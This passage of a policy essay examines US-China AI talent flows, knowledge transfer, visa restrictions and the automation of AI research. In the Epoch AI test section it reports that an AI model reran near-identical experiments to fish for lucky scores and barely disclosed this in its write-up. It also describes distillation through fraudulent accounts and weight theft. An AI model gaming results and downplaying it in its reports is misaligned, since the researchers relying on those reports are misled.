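However, a fourfold lead in talent could matter under that result. If a thousandfold increase in research labour makes progress 25 times as fast, progress grows roughly as labour to the power 0.47. Four times the talent would then make research about 1.9 times as fast. If chips account for the rest of the exponent, five times the chips would make it about 2.4 times as fast. A fourfold lead in talent would therefore cancel most of the American advantage in chips, but China's lead in conference authors is much smaller than that.

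The AI Futures Project accepts that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s, when it might be making enough advanced chips of its own. A student who starts a doctorate at Tsinghua in 2026 will finish in about 2030. Ma and Yang's argument is therefore much better as a forecast for the 2030s than as an account of who is ahead now.

People also mean different things by leading in AI. According to the American bank JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting on wide adoption and on building AI into physical systems. China could succeed with a few good open-weight models and many competent engineers. In that case, the thousands of new degree programmes that teach industrial uses of AI might matter more than the number of authors at NeurIPS.

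### Losses and gains

Each departure can be counted as a loss for one country and a gain for the other. Ma and Yang use the phrase "brain gain vs. brain drain", and Johnston and Zegart come close to the same view when they complain that American institutions train people who leave. This view assumes that a senior researcher's knowledge leaves with the person, that the old employer can no longer use it, and that the new employer could not have got it any other way.

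When researchers leave, their old employer keeps most of the knowledge they worked with. When Wu Yonghui left Google, his colleagues stayed, and Google kept the code and the records of past experiments. It lost his judgement and his future work. Studies of earlier scientists suggest that such losses have modest effects on the people left behind, even close collaborators.

How much a company gains by hiring a researcher depends on what it lacked. Suppose six people at Google know why an expensive experiment failed, and nobody at a Chinese company does. If one of the six moves to the Chinese company, it can avoid the same mistake, and Google still has five people who know. A company that already knew why the experiment failed would gain nothing from that knowledge. Hiring Yao Shunyu probably sped up Tencent's work by a few months, and there is no sign that his departure set OpenAI back by as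 much.

Someone who sees the two countries as rivals could reasonably reply that only the gap between them matters. If OpenAI lost a week and Tencent gained three months, the gap between the companies shrank by more than three months, and it matters little that OpenAI lost less than Tencent gained. This argument holds only if Tencent would not soon have learned the same things without hiring anyone, and Chinese companies have several other ways to learn them.

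### Other ways that knowledge travels

Published papers carry the most knowledge between the United States and China, in both directions. DeepSeek's paper on R1 showed American researchers how to train a reasoning model with a simpler method than the one they had been using. But a paper does not always enable its readers to reproduce the work. Epoch AI's researchers tested this with AI models rather than people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5 the text of a paper on a new training technique and enough computing power to try it, but the model could not match the score in the paper.

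Open-weight models can be used by people who don't know how to build them. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science had trained Meta's Llama further on military conversations to make a model called ChatBIT. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no way to enforce that in China. The academy got Llama without any researcher having to change jobs. Start-ups in the United States likewise build on the Chinese models Kimi and Qwen.

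Companies can also train their models on the answers of a rival's model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of the same practice and called it the core of Chinese companies' strategy. The companies allegedly reached American models through cloud providers and through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from.

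U.S. agencies say that DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 on American models' answers. DeepSeek had denied copying OpenAI's reasoning for R1. Just Security, a law and policy site, takes the American companies' disclosures as proof that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. That is probably true, but it doesn't tell us how much came from engineering. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation matters to China's AI industry. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how these questions are answered.

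Theft is the rarest of these routes in the public record, though the record leaves out thefts that were never discovered. Linwei Ding copied Google's files on its AI data centres while he was setting up a company in China. Files like these hold far more detail about chips and software than anyone could remember. But a thief can't learn from them why Google's engineers chose one design over another, and can't ask the engineers.

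The AI Futures Project thinks this constant leakage and the hiring of rivals' staff keep all the big companies in both countries within about a year of one another. If so, hiring a senior researcher mostly helps a company learn sooner what it would have learned anyway. That fits the estimate of a few months for Tencent.

Hiring researchers, reading papers and copying other models' answers do not simply replace one another. An experienced researcher can explain what the papers leave out, including the experiments that failed, and can tell a team which new papers are worth trying. Soviet mathematicians did this for Americans who had been able to read translated Soviet journals for decades. A company that reads every paper and copies every answer may therefore gain more from an experienced hire than one that does neither.

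### The case for restricting Chinese researchers

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to six American universities in March 2025 about their Chinese students. He called the student visa system a "Trojan horse for Beijing". In the same month another Republican congressman, Riley Moore, introduced a bill to end student visas for all Chinese citizens. The case for measures like these has four premises:

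1. Chinese researchers learn things in the United States that they could not easily learn elsewhere.
2. Some of them take that knowledge to Chinese companies.
3. The Chinese armed forces can use what those companies have.
4. Keeping the researchers out costs the United States less than letting them in.

The moves to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba support the claim that some researchers take valuable knowledge back to China. It is less clear how much of that knowledge reaches the Chinese military, which depends partly on the companies' ties to it.

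The US Defense Department keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" under section 1260H of the defence authorization law for 2021. The definition covers companies that the Chinese armed forces own or control and companies that contribute to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion. The department added Tencent in January 2025. Tencent called this a mistake and denied being a military company or a supplier to one. The listing stops the department from signing contracts with Tencent but does not stop an American researcher from working there.

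Being on the US Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies is weak evidence of what a company does for the army. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the department from putting Xiaomi on an earlier version, for which it had relied largely on the company's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. But in 2025 a judge upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI, mainly because its products have obvious military uses. A more general concern is that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so Tencent might find it hard to refuse a request.

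Even if Tencent gave the army everything it had, the army would gain little from Yao's move. Anyone can download Tencent's main models, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu have released better ones. ChatBIT's makers did not need a Chinese company's help. A researcher who left Google for a Chinese weapons institute would be a much more serious loss for the United States than one who left for Tencent, but none of the best-known movers went to a weapons institute.

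American laboratories also work for their own armed forces. In July 2025, the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Chinese officials could cite this military work as a reason to stop researchers from joining those companies. China has already begun to limit foreign travel by its leading AI staff.

The weakest premise in the argument for restriction concerns the harm to the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese researchers from 2019 to 2025, of whom 87 stayed in the United States and ten went to China. If the American government had kept all 100 out and they had built careers in China instead, China would have had 90 more of them and the United States 87 fewer. This assumes that they would have become equally good researchers in China, which would have been doubtful for people who started their doctorates around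 2012, but DeepSeek's home-grown team makes it easier to believe now. Some would also have gone to Canada, Europe or Singapore. Still, restriction would have had to do a great deal of good in other ways to make up for the difference.

Opponents of restrictions also warn that they send people home. Their most famous example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the California Institute of Technology and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the American government took away his security clearance because it suspected him of being a communist. When he tried to leave for China, officials stopped him and kept him under partial house arrest for five years, hoping that his knowledge would go out of date. He returned in 1955 and went on to lead China's missile programme. Dan Kimball, a former senior Navy official, called forcing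 him out the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

Qian is an extreme case, and most leading AI researchers already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang worry more about attracting students who have not yet come, and recommend research grants and predictable visas.

Narrower restrictions are easier to defend. People the Chinese military has sent abroad are much more likely to go home and work for it, so the calculation above would give a different result for them. Limits on who may copy a laboratory's files apply to staff of every nationality and do not deter students.

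### When AI systems do the research

These arguments all assume that people do the research. Dean Ball, who helped draft the American government's AI plan in 2025, questions that assumption in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He predicts that each American laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that nearly all of the new workers will be AI systems. If that happens, a country's lead of a few thousand human researchers will matter much less, and so will the departure of any one of them.

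Some of the best evidence on how far research has been automated comes from OpenAI, which estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without human help (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so part of the improvement may come from better delegation.

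In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent would rather lose 40 percent of the team's staff, or 30 percent of its computing power, than lose access to the company's AI agents. The question was hypothetical and the respondents like a new tool, but their answers suggest that an agent already does the work of some colleagues. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, though Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind that figure.

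Faster work on tasks does not always mean faster progress, which METR's study of Anthropic measured more directly. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the study, with access to internal test results, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI explained about 80 percent of the speedup. METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

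That study changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

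In a test for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye found that two AI models still fell well short of human researchers at inventing a new post-training method. They gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human researchers' improvement, but it slowed training down, and a fairer comparison gave 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not help.

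Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then barely mentioned it in its write-up. Researchers had to check everything. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the paper, scored highest by partly rebuilding the published technique, but it also fell short of the original result.

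These findings are compatible because agents do a growing share of the work people give them, while people still supply most of the ideas and judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that people still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. When interviewers asked OpenAI's staff about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the staff credited those ideas to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped with key insights about pretraining, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

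As long as this division of labour lasts, automation could make senior researchers more valuable. In October, OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. A researcher who chooses experiments well can therefore get more done, though poor choices also waste more computing. A Chinese company with capable agents but inexperienced leaders would then have even more reason to hire from an American laboratory.

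If AI can do all the work of AI researchers, the country with more chips gains most, because AI researchers run on chips. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as many chips as a leading Chinese one. If those chips also supplied the research labour, the American laboratory could progress almost 3.5 times as fast, although Parrack's estimate is much lower. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" in this way. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where the line appears, examines how far research labour can replace chips. If researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish, adding a million AI researchers would lengthen the queue without speeding up progress much.

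Automating AI research could also help China catch up. A human expert can work in only one place, but anyone who steals a model's weights can run as many copies as their chips allow. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights as well. One theft could transfer more research ability than all the moves since 2024. China would still have fewer chips to run the model on, which is why, in the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, it steals American secrets but never quite catches up.

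Chinese companies may be able to start using AI to improve their chip software without stealing anything. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test of how well AI models can improve software for Huawei's Ascend chips. Anthropic's Opus 5 did best and GPT-5.6 came second, but Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, came third. Better software gets more work out of the same chips, so AI systems could make up for some of China's chip shortage.

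In *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, Whitfill doubts that self-improving AI would secure the American lead. He expects companies to keep their best models for their own use and release much weaker ones, partly to stop competitors from training on the models' answers. That would close off one of the easiest ways for knowledge to reach China. It would also make people who have worked with the unreleased models more valuable to a rival.

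### Effects on safety

Researchers who move between countries can spread ways of making AI safer, but their moves can also make companies race harder. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause and then an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human goals. A company whose rival is six months behind can spend two months on extra tests and still be four months ahead. If hiring narrows the gap to three months, the same delay leaves a lead of only one month. Departures from American laboratories are probably a small part of this pressure, since companies in the same city also race one another.

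Researchers have also used personal ties to argue for restraint. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, who left Princeton for Tsinghua, met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other leading scientists from China and the West in Beijing. They signed a statement that compared their effort to the scientific cooperation that helped prevent nuclear war. It set limits that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Most of the signatories were professors, who do not decide what companies build. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it would work under human supervision.

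The freedom to change jobs gives researchers some influence within their companies. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. A researcher in China with a two-year non-compete and a travel restriction would find it harder to protest this way.

A researcher who has run safety tests at an American company can set them up at a Chinese one, if the new employer wants them. Training a model on another model's answers does not pass on these methods, and Anthropic warns that models trained on Claude's answers without permission are unlikely to keep its protections against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Visa and travel limits reduce the movement of researchers, but they do little to stop companies from copying one another's models.
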